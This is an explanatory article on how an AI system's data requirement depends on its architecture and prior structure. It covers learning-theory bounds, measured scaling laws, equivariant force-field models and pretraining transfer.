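# How the amount of data an AI system needs depends on its design and on how informative the data are

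## What it means for a system to need a certain amount of data

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which systems learn tasks from examples, whereas older software followed rules written by a programmer. A system's data requirement is the number of examples it needs to reach a specified level of performance on a specified task. For example, a spam filter that is allowed to miss one spam message in ten needs fewer examples than one allowed to miss one in a thousand, and neither number applies to a translation system.

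A system's training data are the examples it learns from. In the simplest case, each example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with the right answer, such as "cat". The system is a model, which is a long calculation with a fixed layout, called its architecture, and many adjustable numbers, called its parameters (N stands for how many there are). Training is a search for parameter values that bring the model's answers close to the right ones. The loss measures how far off the answers still are, so lower is better. For a photo classifier, the loss can be the share of wrong answers. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, and its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in six would have a loss of about 1.8.

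A model can memorise its training data, so a low loss on them is weak evidence that it will perform well on new examples. Developers therefore measure the loss on test data, which are not used in training. A plot of test loss against the amount of training data is called a learning curve. For text, the amount is usually measured as D, the number of tokens the model processes in training. The amount of unique data, U, counts each token only once, even if training repeats it. D equals U when training makes a single pass through the data, called an epoch, and exceeds U when it makes more.

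A learning curve shows how a system's loss changes with the amount of training data. The system's data requirement is the amount at which the curve reaches a chosen loss. The curve can come from a mathematical proof or from measurement, and the two give very different answers.

### A guarantee from counting rules

Learning theory starts from a simplified learner. It has a list H of candidate rules, receives n random examples with their right answers, and picks any rule on the list that fits all of them. The sample complexity is the number of examples sufficient for the learner to get within a chosen error, ε, of the best rule available to it, with a chosen probability. If δ is the chance of failure that one will tolerate and |H| the number of rules on the list, it is enough that

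n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

The proof is short, and *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives it in full. Call a rule bad if it is wrong on more than a share ε of inputs. A bad rule agrees with one random example with probability at most 1 − ε, and with n independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is no more than e^(−εn). The list holds at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that at least one of them agrees with all n examples is at most |H|·e^(−εn). Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving for n gives the formula. The ln|H| term accounts for the extra examples needed to search a list rather than test one finished rule. At ε = 0.05, doubling the number of rules adds only about 14 examples.

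Suppose the task is to predict one yes/no answer from 20 yes/no inputs, such as symptoms that a patient has or lacks, with ε and δ both set to 0.05. The learner considers only conjunctions, which are rules like "yes if symptom 3 is present, symptom 8 is absent and symptom 15 is present". Each symptom can be required to be present, required to be absent or ignored, so there are 3^20 possible rules, about 3.5 billion. The natural logarithm of that number is 21.97, and ln(1/0.05) is 3.00. Dividing their sum by 0.05 gives about 500 examples. Mohri's *Learning with Finite Hypothesis Sets* works through a smaller case (ten inputs, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.02, 149 examples) and describes a learning procedure that starts with every possible condition and removes each one that a positive example violates.

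Now suppose the learner allows every possible rule. There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 different patients, and a rule can assign yes or no to each of them independently, so the list has 2^1,048,576 entries. The formula then gives a requirement of about 14.5 million examples, nearly fourteen times the number of distinct patients.

Even here, the formula overestimates how much data is needed. Consider a learner that memorises the answers it has seen and guesses the rest by coin toss. If all patients are equally common, its expected error is half the share of patients it has not seen, so to reach 5% it must have seen 90% of them, or about 944,000. Because random sampling produces repeats, this takes about 2.4 million draws, which is fewer than 14.5 million but still means seeing nearly every patient. Data efficiency compares how much data different methods need to reach the same result, so a method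 that needs a fifth as much is five times more data-efficient. When the true rule is a conjunction, the learner that assumed so is several thousand times more data-efficient than the one that assumed nothing.

### Why no learner can do without assumptions

The no-free-lunch theorem shows that a better algorithm cannot make up for a lack of assumptions about the task. In the version that Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove, the number of training examples is less than half the number of possible inputs (less than 524,288 in the symptoms example). For any learning algorithm, there is then some task on which it has at least a one-in-seven chance of ending up with an error rate of one eighth or more, although a different learner would get that task exactly right.

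The case of a single patient missing from the training data shows why. Every possible rule has a partner that agrees with it on everyone except this patient. Both rules generate the same training data, so the algorithm gives the same answer for this patient under both, which is right for one rule and wrong for the other. Averaged over all rules, the algorithm is therefore wrong half the time on cases it has not seen, and for at least one rule its error rate must be at least that high. *No-Free-Lunch Theorem for ML* (2026) puts the textbook's argument into a form that a computer can check. An older result by David Wolpert, restated in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023), is likewise that every learner scores 50% on unseen cases when averaged over all yes/no problems.

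So a system can generalise only if something favours some answers over others before it is trained on the current data. Here, "prior structure" means everything that does this, whether a designer built it in or it came from earlier training.

Wrong assumptions limit how accurate a learner can become. If the true rule is "any two of these five symptoms", no conjunction expresses it and more examples will not help. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David split a learner's error into two parts. Approximation error is the error of the best rule on the list, and more data do not reduce it. Estimation error is the additional error from picking a worse rule than that one, and it shrinks as data accumulate. When no rule on the list fits perfectly, the number of examples sufficient for the guarantee also rises, to 2·ln(2|H|/δ)/ε², or about 20,500 for the conjunctions. The guarantee is then only that the chosen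 rule's error is within five percentage points of the best conjunction's.

Many useful lists of rules are infinite because their parameters can take any value. For infinite lists of yes/no rules, the VC dimension (named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis) replaces ln|H|. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the list can produce every possible pattern of answers. The sample complexity grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension, and if the VC dimension is infinite, no number of examples is enough for a guarantee.

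### Why the guarantees overstate what neural networks need

Neural networks, the models behind nearly all current AI systems, consist of layers of simple arithmetic units with thousands to trillions of parameters. By the counting argument, they should need far more data than they do. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained an image network with 1,649,402 parameters on CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. Without any of the usual techniques for discouraging memorisation, the network fitted every training image and still classified about 86% of the test images correctly. If each parameter takes up 32 bits, the network can express at most 2^(32 × 1,649,402) rules. The formula then gives about 257 million examples, roughly 5,000 times as many as the network was trained on,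 as the number needed to guarantee an error rate of about 14%.

In the same experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the true labels with random ones and trained the network again. It still fitted all 50,000 images, but its test accuracy was 9.8%, no better than guessing. A guarantee based only on which rules the network can express must be the same for both sets of labels. Because it has to hold for the random labels, it can't guarantee better than guessing on the real ones. Such bounds are called "vacuous" because they allow an error rate as high as guessing would give, or even one above 100%. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux, Marcus and Roger, 2026) describes this as normal for networks with many more parameters than their data would seem to justify.

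What the count misses is that neither tasks nor networks treat all rules alike. Nearly all conceivable datasets are incompressible, meaning that no description of them is much shorter than the full listing. Goldblum and colleagues show that real ones compress well, and that networks lean the same way: even language models with random, untrained parameters favour simple sequences. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that theory has long had a way to express this. Give each rule h a weight P(h) before seeing any data, with the weights adding up to one. With probability 1 − δ, for an error rate between 0 and 1,

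true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The size of the list no longer appears explicitly in the bound. If all rules have equal weight, ln(1/P(h)) equals ln|H| again. But if simple rules have more weight and the network learns a simple rule, this term is small, however many complicated rules the network could have expressed. In practice, one can measure simplicity by the size of the compressed model file.

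Bounds that use such structure are much better, though still loose. For a network with 390,410 parameters and a measured test error of 1.02%, *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) reports a classical bound of 287.7% and a new one of 9.38%. Lotfi, Kuang and Amos (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, obtained informative bounds for language models as large as Meta's LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion parameters. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, found that such bounds tighten as models and data grow together. These results explain much of why networks can learn from so little data, but a bound about nine times the measured error is still a poor basis for deciding how much data to buy.

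### The measured learning curve

Developers who need a number therefore measure it. They train the same kind of model on larger and larger portions of a dataset, record the test loss each time and fit a curve. Over a wide range the curve has a simple form:

L = E + B·D^(−β)

L is the test loss after training on D tokens or examples. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. Part of E comes from real unpredictability, since no model can predict with certainty which of several good words a writer will choose, and part comes from what a model of the given size cannot represent. The remaining term, B·D^(−β), is the reducible loss, which more data can remove. B sets its scale, and the data exponent β sets how fast it falls as D grows.

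Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, showed this pattern in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They divide the curve into three parts. With very few examples, a model does little better than guessing. Its error then falls as a power law over a long stretch, and finally levels off at the floor.

The exponent β determines how much more data an improvement requires. To halve the reducible loss, D must grow by a factor of k = 2^(1/β), since k^(−β) must equal 1/2. In the classical guarantees, error falls as 1/n when some rule fits everything (an exponent of 1) and as 1/√n when none does (an exponent of 0.5), so halving it takes two and four times the data, respectively. Hestness and colleagues measured exponents between 0.07 and 0.35. Halving takes about seven times the data at 0.35 and about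 20,000 times at 0.07. The guarantees thus greatly overestimate how much data a network needs to become useful and, on these measurements, underestimate how much more each further improvement requires.

Some of the lowest exponents may be partly due to how the curves were fitted. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, warn that leaving out the floor term E can make an exponent appear less than half its true value, and the 2017 work left it out when fitting its overall curves. Its German-to-English translation results suggest such an effect. The exponent was 0.128 for the overall curve, but 0.30 and 0.36 for two models of fixed size whose fits included a floor.

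Even a careful fit can give wrong values. The best-known values for language models come from the Chinchilla experiments, more than 400 training runs that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and fitted the same formula, which has a further term for model size. They got E = 1.82, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366, where the original had 1.69, 411 and 0.285. The original fitting program had stopped too early. Starting from 100 billion tokens, halving the reducible loss due to limited data would take a total of about 670 billion tokens on the corrected fit and 1.14 trillion on the original one.

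| Data exponent β | Origin | Growth in data that halves the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Classical guarantee, some rule fits everything | 2 times |
| 0.5 | Classical guarantee, no rule fits everything | 4 times |
| 0.366 | Chinchilla data, refit by Besiroglu and colleagues | 6.7 times |
| 0.285 | Chinchilla data, original fit | 11.4 times |
| 0.128 | Translation, Hestness and colleagues | 225 times |
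| 0.07 | Lowest value in Hestness and colleagues | 20,000 times |

One explanation for why learning curves follow a power law is that some situations are much more common in the data than others. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) models a world of K separate situations, each of which the learner masters on meeting it. If all are equally common, the share still unmastered falls quickly, as e^(−D/K), just as it did for the learner that memorised patients. If a few are common and many others are rare, as with words in a language, new data mostly repeat what the learner already knows and the curve becomes a power law. This cannot be the full explanation, because Barkeshli and colleagues also found power-law learning curves, with an average exponent of 0.75, when they trained small models on random walks through a random network of about 8,000 points, where nothing in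 the data follows a power law.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the step that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities fixes the exponent for today's language models at about 1/3, and that data and design change only B. The corrected Chinchilla value is within two standard errors of 1/3, and Hestness and colleagues had already noticed that better architectures lowered the curve without making it steeper. Barkeshli and colleagues, however, found exponents near 0.5 for small language models. These hardly changed when they simplified the text, so the results fit the idea of a stable exponent but not the value of 1/3. The question is open, and measured exponents don't generalize well in any case. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) limits each exponent to the model family and range of data used to measure it, and *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more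 than 50 papers, found that differences in set-up and fitting method can change a study's conclusions.

A fixed exponent would still leave plenty of room for design. Solving the power law for D gives the data requirement for a target loss L:

D = (B / (L − E))^(1/β)

With β at 1/3, a change of architecture or data that halves B cuts the requirement to one eighth.

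## Building known structure into the architecture

A designer who already knows something about the right answer can choose an architecture that cannot express rules contradicting that knowledge. This leaves fewer candidate rules to tell apart during training, as with the learner limited to conjunctions. The best-known example comes from image recognition.

### One detector for the whole image

A small colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, three for each pixel. In a fully connected network, every unit in the first layer has a separate parameter for each of these numbers. Training may make one unit respond to a cat's ear in the top left corner, but different parameters handle the bottom right corner. The network will therefore miss an ear there until it has been trained on enough images with ears in that position.

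A convolutional network uses small detectors instead. A detector that covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has 27 parameters. The network applies it at every position in the image, with the same 27 values each time, and records the results in a map of where the detector's pattern occurs. Later layers apply further detectors to these maps to pick out larger patterns. The design assumes that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Training on an image with an ear in one corner therefore also improves the detection of ears in the other corners.

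If the cat moves ten pixels to the right, its marks on the map also move ten pixels to the right. This property is called equivariance, which means that a transformation of the input produces a matching transformation of the output. Averaging the map over all positions gives a result that does not change when the cat moves, a special case called invariance.

Having fewer parameters does not fully explain why convolutional networks need less data. A large enough fully connected network can compute the same function as any convolutional one if most of its parameters are zero and the rest have matching values, so it can also represent the right rule. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, proved that ordinary training of a fully connected network can still need far more examples to find that rule.

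Their simplest case shows why. Each input is a list of d numbers, all zero except one, which is +1 or −1, and the right answer is the sign of that number. Standard training of a fully connected network, starting from random parameters, treats all directions in input space alike. The network's prediction for a new input can therefore depend only on the angles between that input and the training inputs. If the non-zero entry is in a position not seen in training, the input is at right angles to every training input, whatever the entry's sign, so the network does no better than chance. After d/2 examples, at least half the positions are still unseen, so the error rate is at least one quarter. A convolutional detector one entry wide, with its outputs summed over all positions, needs only one example.

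The main theorem concerns a slightly richer task: given d random numbers, decide whether the squares of the first half add up to more than the squares of the second half. A fully connected network needs on the order of d² examples, while a convolutional network needs a number that does not grow with d. For an input the size of the small photograph, d² is about 9.4 million, although the theorem does not specify the constant factor. When the network is trained with Adam, a popular method that adjusts the step size for each parameter separately, it no longer treats all directions alike, and Li and colleagues could prove only a gap of order d. They designed these tasks for the proofs, so the theorem does not show how many examples a network needs to recognise cats. In their experiments, however, convolutional networks also did consistently better on real photographs when the task was to decide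 which of two colour channels was stronger overall.

### Forces that turn with the molecule

Molecules have a further symmetry. An interatomic potential is a model that predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each atom from their positions and elements. Chemists use these models to simulate how materials and drugs behave. The training examples come from quantum-mechanical calculations, whose computing time typically grows with the cube of the system's size, so needing fewer examples saves a significant amount of money.

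Consider a water molecule with one stretched bond. The force on the outlying hydrogen atom is an arrow that points back along the bond. If the molecule turns by 90 degrees, its energy stays the same and every force arrow turns by 90 degrees. In symbols,

f(g·x) = ρ(g)·f(x)

where x is the molecule, g a rotation, f the model and ρ(g) the effect of the rotation on the output. For energy, ρ(g) changes nothing. For forces, it turns the arrows. Nothing makes an ordinary network obey this equation. It can predict the right force for an upright molecule and a wrong one for the same molecule on its side.

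A simple formula shows how an architecture can exclude such answers. Let the force on atom i be a sum over its neighbours j:

F_i = Σ_j w(r_ij)·u_ij

Here r_ij is the distance to the neighbour, u_ij is an arrow of length one that points towards it, and w is a function that training can shape freely. Rotating the molecule doesn't change the distances, so the values of w stay the same. The arrows all turn with the molecule, so their sum does too. This holds for any setting of the parameters, including the random ones at the start of training. The data only have to determine w, a function of a single number.

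Real forces also depend on how several neighbours are arranged together. Modern equivariant networks therefore attach several kinds of quantity to each atom and combine them only by operations that give consistent results when the atoms are rotated. Each quantity has an order, ℓ. Plain numbers have order 0, arrows have order 1, and higher orders describe finer directional patterns.

Theory gives the exact amount of data a symmetry saves in kernel regression, an older method that predicts by comparing a new input with the training inputs. The transformations that leave the right answer unchanged form the symmetry group. Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, proved that building in a finite group divides the number of examples needed by the number of members in the group. A square tile that looks the same after quarter turns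 and reflections has eight symmetries, so a learner with these built in needs one eighth of the data. *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021) shows that this full saving is a limit the learner approaches as the number of examples grows.

Rotations in space form an infinite group, and here the theorem of Tahmasebi and Jegelka gives a different kind of saving. The excess error is proportional to

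(σ²·V / n)^(s/(s + d/2))

where n is the number of examples, σ² the noise in the answers, s the smoothness of the target, and V and d the volume and dimension of the space of inputs that remain distinct once rotated copies count as one. Rotations can remove up to three dimensions. If d falls from 6 to 3 and s is 4, the exponent rises from 0.57 to 0.73, and halving the error takes 2.6 times the data instead of 3.4 times. Symmetry can thus make a learning curve steeper as well as lower. For large inputs, however, three dimensions hardly matter. Thirty atoms have 90 coordinates, and with s at 50, going from 90 dimensions to 87 raises the exponent only from 0.526 to 0.535.

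### What the force-field experiments measured

The most quoted saving in data comes from NequIP, a model that predicts the forces between atoms, which Batzner, Musaelian and colleagues (2021) presented in *E(3)-Equivariant Graph Neural Networks for Data-Efficient and Accurate Interatomic Potentials*. They trained it on 133 structures of liquid water and ice and compared it with DeepMD, an earlier model trained on 133,500. NequIP's force error for liquid water was 12.2 millielectronvolts per ångström, against 40.4 for DeepMD, and its force errors were also lower for all three kinds of ice.

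The factor of one thousand applies only to forces in this one system. In the same runs, NequIP's energy errors were higher than DeepMD's, at 1.7 compared with 1.0 meV per molecule for the liquid, and 4.3 to 12.7 compared with at most 0.8 for the ices. When Batzner and colleagues gave energy more weight in training, the energy errors mostly fell, but the force errors became worse than DeepMD's on three of the four systems. A structure of N atoms also supplies 3N + 1 numbers to learn from, three force components for each atom and one energy, so 133 structures contain much more information than 133 single values would. The two models also differ in many ways besides equivariance.

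Another comparison by Batzner and colleagues shows a smaller reduction in data. An older network trained on 1,303 structures of water had a force error of about 120 meV/Å. NequIP's error was 130 meV/Å with 100 structures and 103 meV/Å with 250, so it needed between a thirteenth and a fifth of the data to match the older network.

A controlled test varied the highest order that NequIP used. On aspirin, with 1,000 training structures, the force error was 41.9 meV/Å at order 0, 12.9 at order 1, which adds arrows (vectors), and 8.7 and 8.5 at orders 2 and 3. All four versions obey rotation symmetry, because NequIP derives its forces from an energy that rotation cannot change. The test therefore measures the value of passing directions through the layers, and is only weak evidence about the value of the symmetry alone. On water, adding arrows also made the error fall faster as the training data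 grew, while higher orders lowered the error without making it fall faster.

That steeper curve matters because earlier measurements had suggested that a better architecture lowers the curve without changing its exponent. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, tested this on a far larger scale, using 34 million molecules with about 920 million atoms. They trained four architectures in a range of sizes, and each model was trained on each molecule at most once. They recorded the validation loss as the data accumulated and fitted a power law in data and model size to each architecture's results.

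The first architecture received the raw positions of neighbouring atoms and had no built-in rotation symmetry. EGNN used vectors to represent directions. GemNet-OC used only distances and angles, computed from groups of up to four atoms. eSEN also used tensors of order 2 and above.

| Architecture | Built-in geometry | Data exponent β (95% interval) | Data needed to halve the error | Data needed to cut it to a tenth |
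|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | None for rotation | 0.31 (0.30–0.37) | 9.4 times | 1,700 times |
| EGNN | Arrows | 0.39 (0.38–0.40) | 5.9 times | 370 times |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among four atoms | 0.50 (0.44–0.54) | 4 times | 100 times |
| eSEN | Higher-order quantities | 0.75 (0.66–0.89) | 2.5 times | 22 times |

The last two columns, 2^(1/β) and 10^(1/β), refer to the reducible loss. They show why a difference in exponent matters more than a difference in scale. A model with a lower B has the same proportional advantage at every dataset size, but the advantage of a larger β grows as the target becomes stricter. The fitted floor was close to zero for all four architectures, so the differences here are not explained by a missing floor term, which seems to have distorted some older exponents. The ranking also held when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh plotted loss against computation,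 measured in either arithmetic operations or hours on the same type of chip.

However, the four architectures differ in more than symmetry. GemNet-OC passes no vectors between its layers and still beats EGNN, probably because it processes four atoms at a time while the others process two. The largest eSEN model had 3.7 million parameters, while the largest unconstrained model had 79 million. The best evidence that higher order itself helps is that eSEN's loss fell faster with computation when its maximum order rose from 2 to 4. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also point out that removing three rotational dimensions from a molecule's many coordinates cannot account for changes this large, so theory does not yet explain their result.

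Equivariance alone does not guarantee that error falls quickly as data are added. *Scaling Laws for Neural Material Models* (Trikha, Chu and colleagues, 2025) reports an exponent of only 0.242 for EquiformerV2, another equivariant network, on inorganic crystals. With that exponent, halving the error takes about 17.5 times as much data.

### The case for learning the structure instead

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued against this approach in a 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson". As Ngo and Ravanbakhsh summarise it, methods that encode human knowledge about a problem often do worse in the long run, because models can learn the same structure on their own given enough scale. On this view, needing less data is a temporary advantage. Datasets grow and computation gets cheaper, while the restrictions and slow special-purpose operations in the architecture remain.

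The history of image recognition partly supports Sutton. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other, so it assumes much less than a convolutional network about which pixels belong together. The first vision transformers, in 2020, did worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on about a million images, but better when trained on hundreds of millions. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) examined 410 image models and found that larger datasets, larger models and modern training methods improved equivariance much more than architectural changes designed to improve it. The convolutional networks tested in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023) still learned more equivariance to shifts and rotations than the vision transformers did. Good image recognition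 no longer requires convolution, but the assumptions built into convolution remain useful when images are scarce.

Data augmentation is the usual way to teach a network a symmetry it lacks. For each pass through the data, the developer rotates every molecule at random and applies the same rotation to the known forces. The rotated copies need no new quantum calculations, so augmentation uses more computation but no more unique data.

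Whether a model can practically learn a symmetry from transformed copies of its data depends on the symmetry. In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) estimate how many copies each symmetry requires if a potential can change noticeably over 0.1 Å. A sphere with a radius of 4 Å around an atom fits 4π·4²/0.1², or about 20,000, patches of that size, so learning rotation takes about 20,000 copies. That is feasible, especially since a large dataset already contains similar groups of atoms in many orientations. Learning shifts inside a box 10 Å wide would take about a million copies. The order in which a file lists the atoms should not matter either, but 30 neighbours can be listed in 30! orders, about 3 × 10^32. Modern potentials therefore almost always build in shifts and reordering, even those that their developers call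 unconstrained, and the dispute is mainly about whether to build in rotation.

In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) trained an ordinary transformer and an equivariant one to predict how rigid objects move and collide. They varied the amount of unique data over five orders of magnitude while holding computation fixed. On small datasets, the equivariant model performed far better, but augmenting the ordinary transformer's training data closed this gap once training ran for thousands of epochs.

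When data were unlimited, the equivariant model still had about half the loss of the ordinary transformer at every budget from 10^16 to 10^19 arithmetic operations. According to the curve that Brehmer and colleagues fitted, the transformer would need about 13 times the computation to reach the same loss. This advantage may be smaller in practice, because equivariant operations run less efficiently on current chips. Two models with the same theoretical operation count differed by up to a factor of ten in training time.

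Developers of leading scientific models have made the choice Sutton would make. AlphaFold 3, the 2024 version of Google DeepMind's system that predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules, relaxed the strict equivariance of its predecessors and relied on augmentation. Bigi and colleagues scaled up a potential called PET (Point-Edge Transformer), which learns to handle rotation from augmented data. A version with 730 million parameters matched the best equivariant models on a standard test of finding stable materials. A smaller version, trained on a common molecular dataset, had lower energy errors than eSEN on all seven groups of test molecules and lower force errors on five. It made three times as many passes through the data as eSEN, but Bigi and colleagues estimate that the two models used about the same total computation.

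PET learns rotation symmetry well but not exactly. *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* (Domina, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tracked this symmetry over 2,000 epochs of training. For roughly the first 20, the predicted forces behaved like plain numbers, which don't change when the molecule rotates. Then they abruptly began to rotate with it. After training, the median ratio of symmetry error to total error was 10% for energies and 31% for forces. On the much stricter scale in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026), potentials score close to 1 if rotation symmetry is built in and close to 0 if they learn it.

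Training can also encourage symmetry directly. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (Elhag, Raja and colleagues, 2025) added a term to the loss that penalises a transformer when its internal description of a molecule fails to change predictably under rotation. With one million molecules, the force error was 255 meV/Å, compared with 600 meV/Å for the same transformer with augmentation alone. With two and four million, the force error was still lower than with augmentation alone, but the two methods had similar energy errors per atom.

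Ngo and Ravanbakhsh are less optimistic about both remedies. When they repeated 1% of their data 100 times, augmentation prevented overfitting and gave the same relation between loss and computation as fresh data. But eSEN still performed better, by a margin that grew with computation. They also tried a simpler penalty for asymmetric predictions than Elhag and colleagues used. It slightly raised the data exponent but did not make loss fall faster with computation.

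Their results seem to conflict with PET's success. One likely reason is that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used a basic network as their unconstrained model, after finding ordinary transformers unstable on this task, while PET is a carefully developed transformer with up to nine times as many parameters. The low exponent of 0.31 may therefore be partly due to that network rather than the missing symmetry. Brehmer and colleagues also measured a much higher data exponent with symmetry than without, 0.73 against 0.38. But the ordinary transformer gained more from additional parameters, so the two models improved at similar rates as computation grew. The evidence that built-in symmetry saves data is therefore much stronger than the evidence that its advantage keeps growing with scale.

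### When built-in structure pays, and when the assumption is false

Built-in structure is most valuable when the symmetry is exact and each example is hard to produce. A laboratory that can run only a few hundred quantum calculations has good reason to choose an equivariant potential. With millions of structures and enough computation for many epochs, it could choose PET for its speed and lose little accuracy. Symmetries with too many variants to learn by augmentation, such as reordering the atoms, belong in the architecture however much data is available. Built-in symmetry also holds for inputs unlike the training data, whereas *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* found that learned symmetry becomes less exact on such inputs.

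A false assumption causes approximation error, which more data cannot remove. For example, a network with built-in invariance to rotation has to give a 6 and a 9 the same label, because a 9 looks like an upside-down 6. Omitting an input can have the same effect. The laws of motion are the same in every orientation only if the direction of gravity turns along with the objects, so Brehmer and colleagues gave their models this direction as an input. Without it, an equivariant model would predict that a ball initially at rest hovers, however many falling balls were in its training data. The ball looks the same after any rotation, so its predicted movement must be the same too, and this is possible only if the ball doesn't move. An unconstrained network could learn from the same data that things fall down.

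Even when the symmetry is real, an architecture can implement it in a way that excludes the right answer. Equivariant networks limit the order of the quantities they carry, because the computation needed to combine them rises steeply with the order. Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties*, tested this limit on an electronic property of slightly disordered gold crystals that has components up to order 6. They fitted MACE, a widely used equivariant potential, to one structure and tested it on 99 others. It could not fit components whose order was too high to reach even by multiplying its internal quantities. When it could reach a component only by multiplying lower-order quantities, it fitted the training structure but often did no better on new ones than a prediction of zero. It succeeded reliably only when its internal quantities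 included some of the same order as the component. Raising the limit from 2 to 6 multiplies the computation by 729 with the simplest method of combining the quantities, which scales as the sixth power of the order.

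## Learning the prior structure from other data first

A designer can build in only the structure that someone has written down, such as a rotation symmetry. A model can learn much more structure by training on other data first. In pretraining, it learns from a large and varied dataset. In fine-tuning, it then trains further on a smaller dataset for one task. Pretraining moves most of the data requirement to an earlier stage, where many tasks can share it.

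Learning from other data first matters for systems that read words from brain activity, because their intended users are paralysed patients, who cannot easily supply dozens of hours of labelled recordings. In *MEG-XL*, Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026) pretrained a model on about 300 hours of recordings from hundreds of people who were resting, moving or listening to speech. This pretraining required no labels, because the model learned by predicting the 40% of each recording that was hidden from it. After further training on about one hour of labelled recordings, the model could decode words as well as an earlier system trained on 50 hours.

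MEG-XL's advantage was largest when labelled data were scarce. In one test, with 13% of the labelled recordings, MEG-XL scored 54.9 and the next-best pretrained model scored 26.3. With all the recordings, another model scored 62.3 and MEG-XL scored 61.2. Systems without pretraining also catch up if one person supplies many hours of recordings.

Pretraining has similarly reduced the data needed in other fields. *DARWIN* (2026) describes a model that estimates chlorophyll in seawater. After pretraining, it had a lower error with 10% of the training data than the same network trained from scratch on all of it. In *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (2026), a pretrained model for payment data needed only a quarter of the labels to beat an identical network trained from scratch on all of them.

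### Three ways to reuse a pretrained model

Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all of the model's parameters, starting from their pretrained values. An image model that already detects fur, ears and whiskers only has to learn which combinations go with the new labels. But training on a small dataset can overwrite useful things the model learned earlier.

A second method keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the additional parameters form a correction to the model's large tables of numbers. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million entries. LoRA writes the correction as the product of a 4,096-by-8 table and an 8-by-4,096 table, which together have 65,536 entries, or 0.4% as many. This restricts how far the model can move from its pretrained state and makes it less able to memorise a small dataset. According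 to the survey *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025), the best fine-tuning method depends on the task and the amount of data.

The third method, in-context learning, changes no parameters. The user puts a few examples into the prompt, and the model continues the pattern. This works partly because of attention, the operation a transformer uses to combine information from different positions in a text. Some attention units, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make the token that followed it more likely to come next. If a prompt says that "dax" means "red", such a unit helps the model answer "red" when "dax" appears again. The model needs very few examples this way, but it has to process them again in every new conversation.

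### How much data pretraining replaces

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured the saving in units of data. They trained language models of many sizes on Python code. Some started from scratch, while others had first learned from 24 billion characters of English text. For each pretrained model, Hernandez and colleagues worked out how much more Python a model of the same size would have needed from scratch to reach the same loss. They named this amount the effective data transferred, D_T, and found that

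D_T = k·D_F^a·N^b

where D_F is the number of characters of Python used in fine-tuning and N the number of parameters. For English text, k was 19,000, a was 0.18 and b was 0.38. The formula holds only when Python is scarce, meaning at most a tenth of what would bring the model close to its best possible loss.

For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives a D_T of about 140 million characters, or 470 times the Python used. Hernandez and colleagues read a factor of about 1,000 from the measured curves for this case, so the formula is a rough guide.

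D_T is the amount of extra Python that a model trained from scratch would need to match the pretrained one. Because the exponent a is small, ten times as much Python for fine-tuning increases D_T by only about half, so D_T per character of fine-tuning data falls by a factor of 6.6. Making the model ten times larger multiplies D_T by 2.4, an increase that would otherwise take roughly 100 times as much fine-tuning data. Large pretrained models can therefore learn from datasets so small that they would be nearly useless to a small model.

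How close the earlier data are to the task also matters. When half of the pretraining data were code in other programming languages, k rose to 210,000 and a fell to 0.096. Together, these changes make D_T almost four times larger in the 40-million-parameter example.

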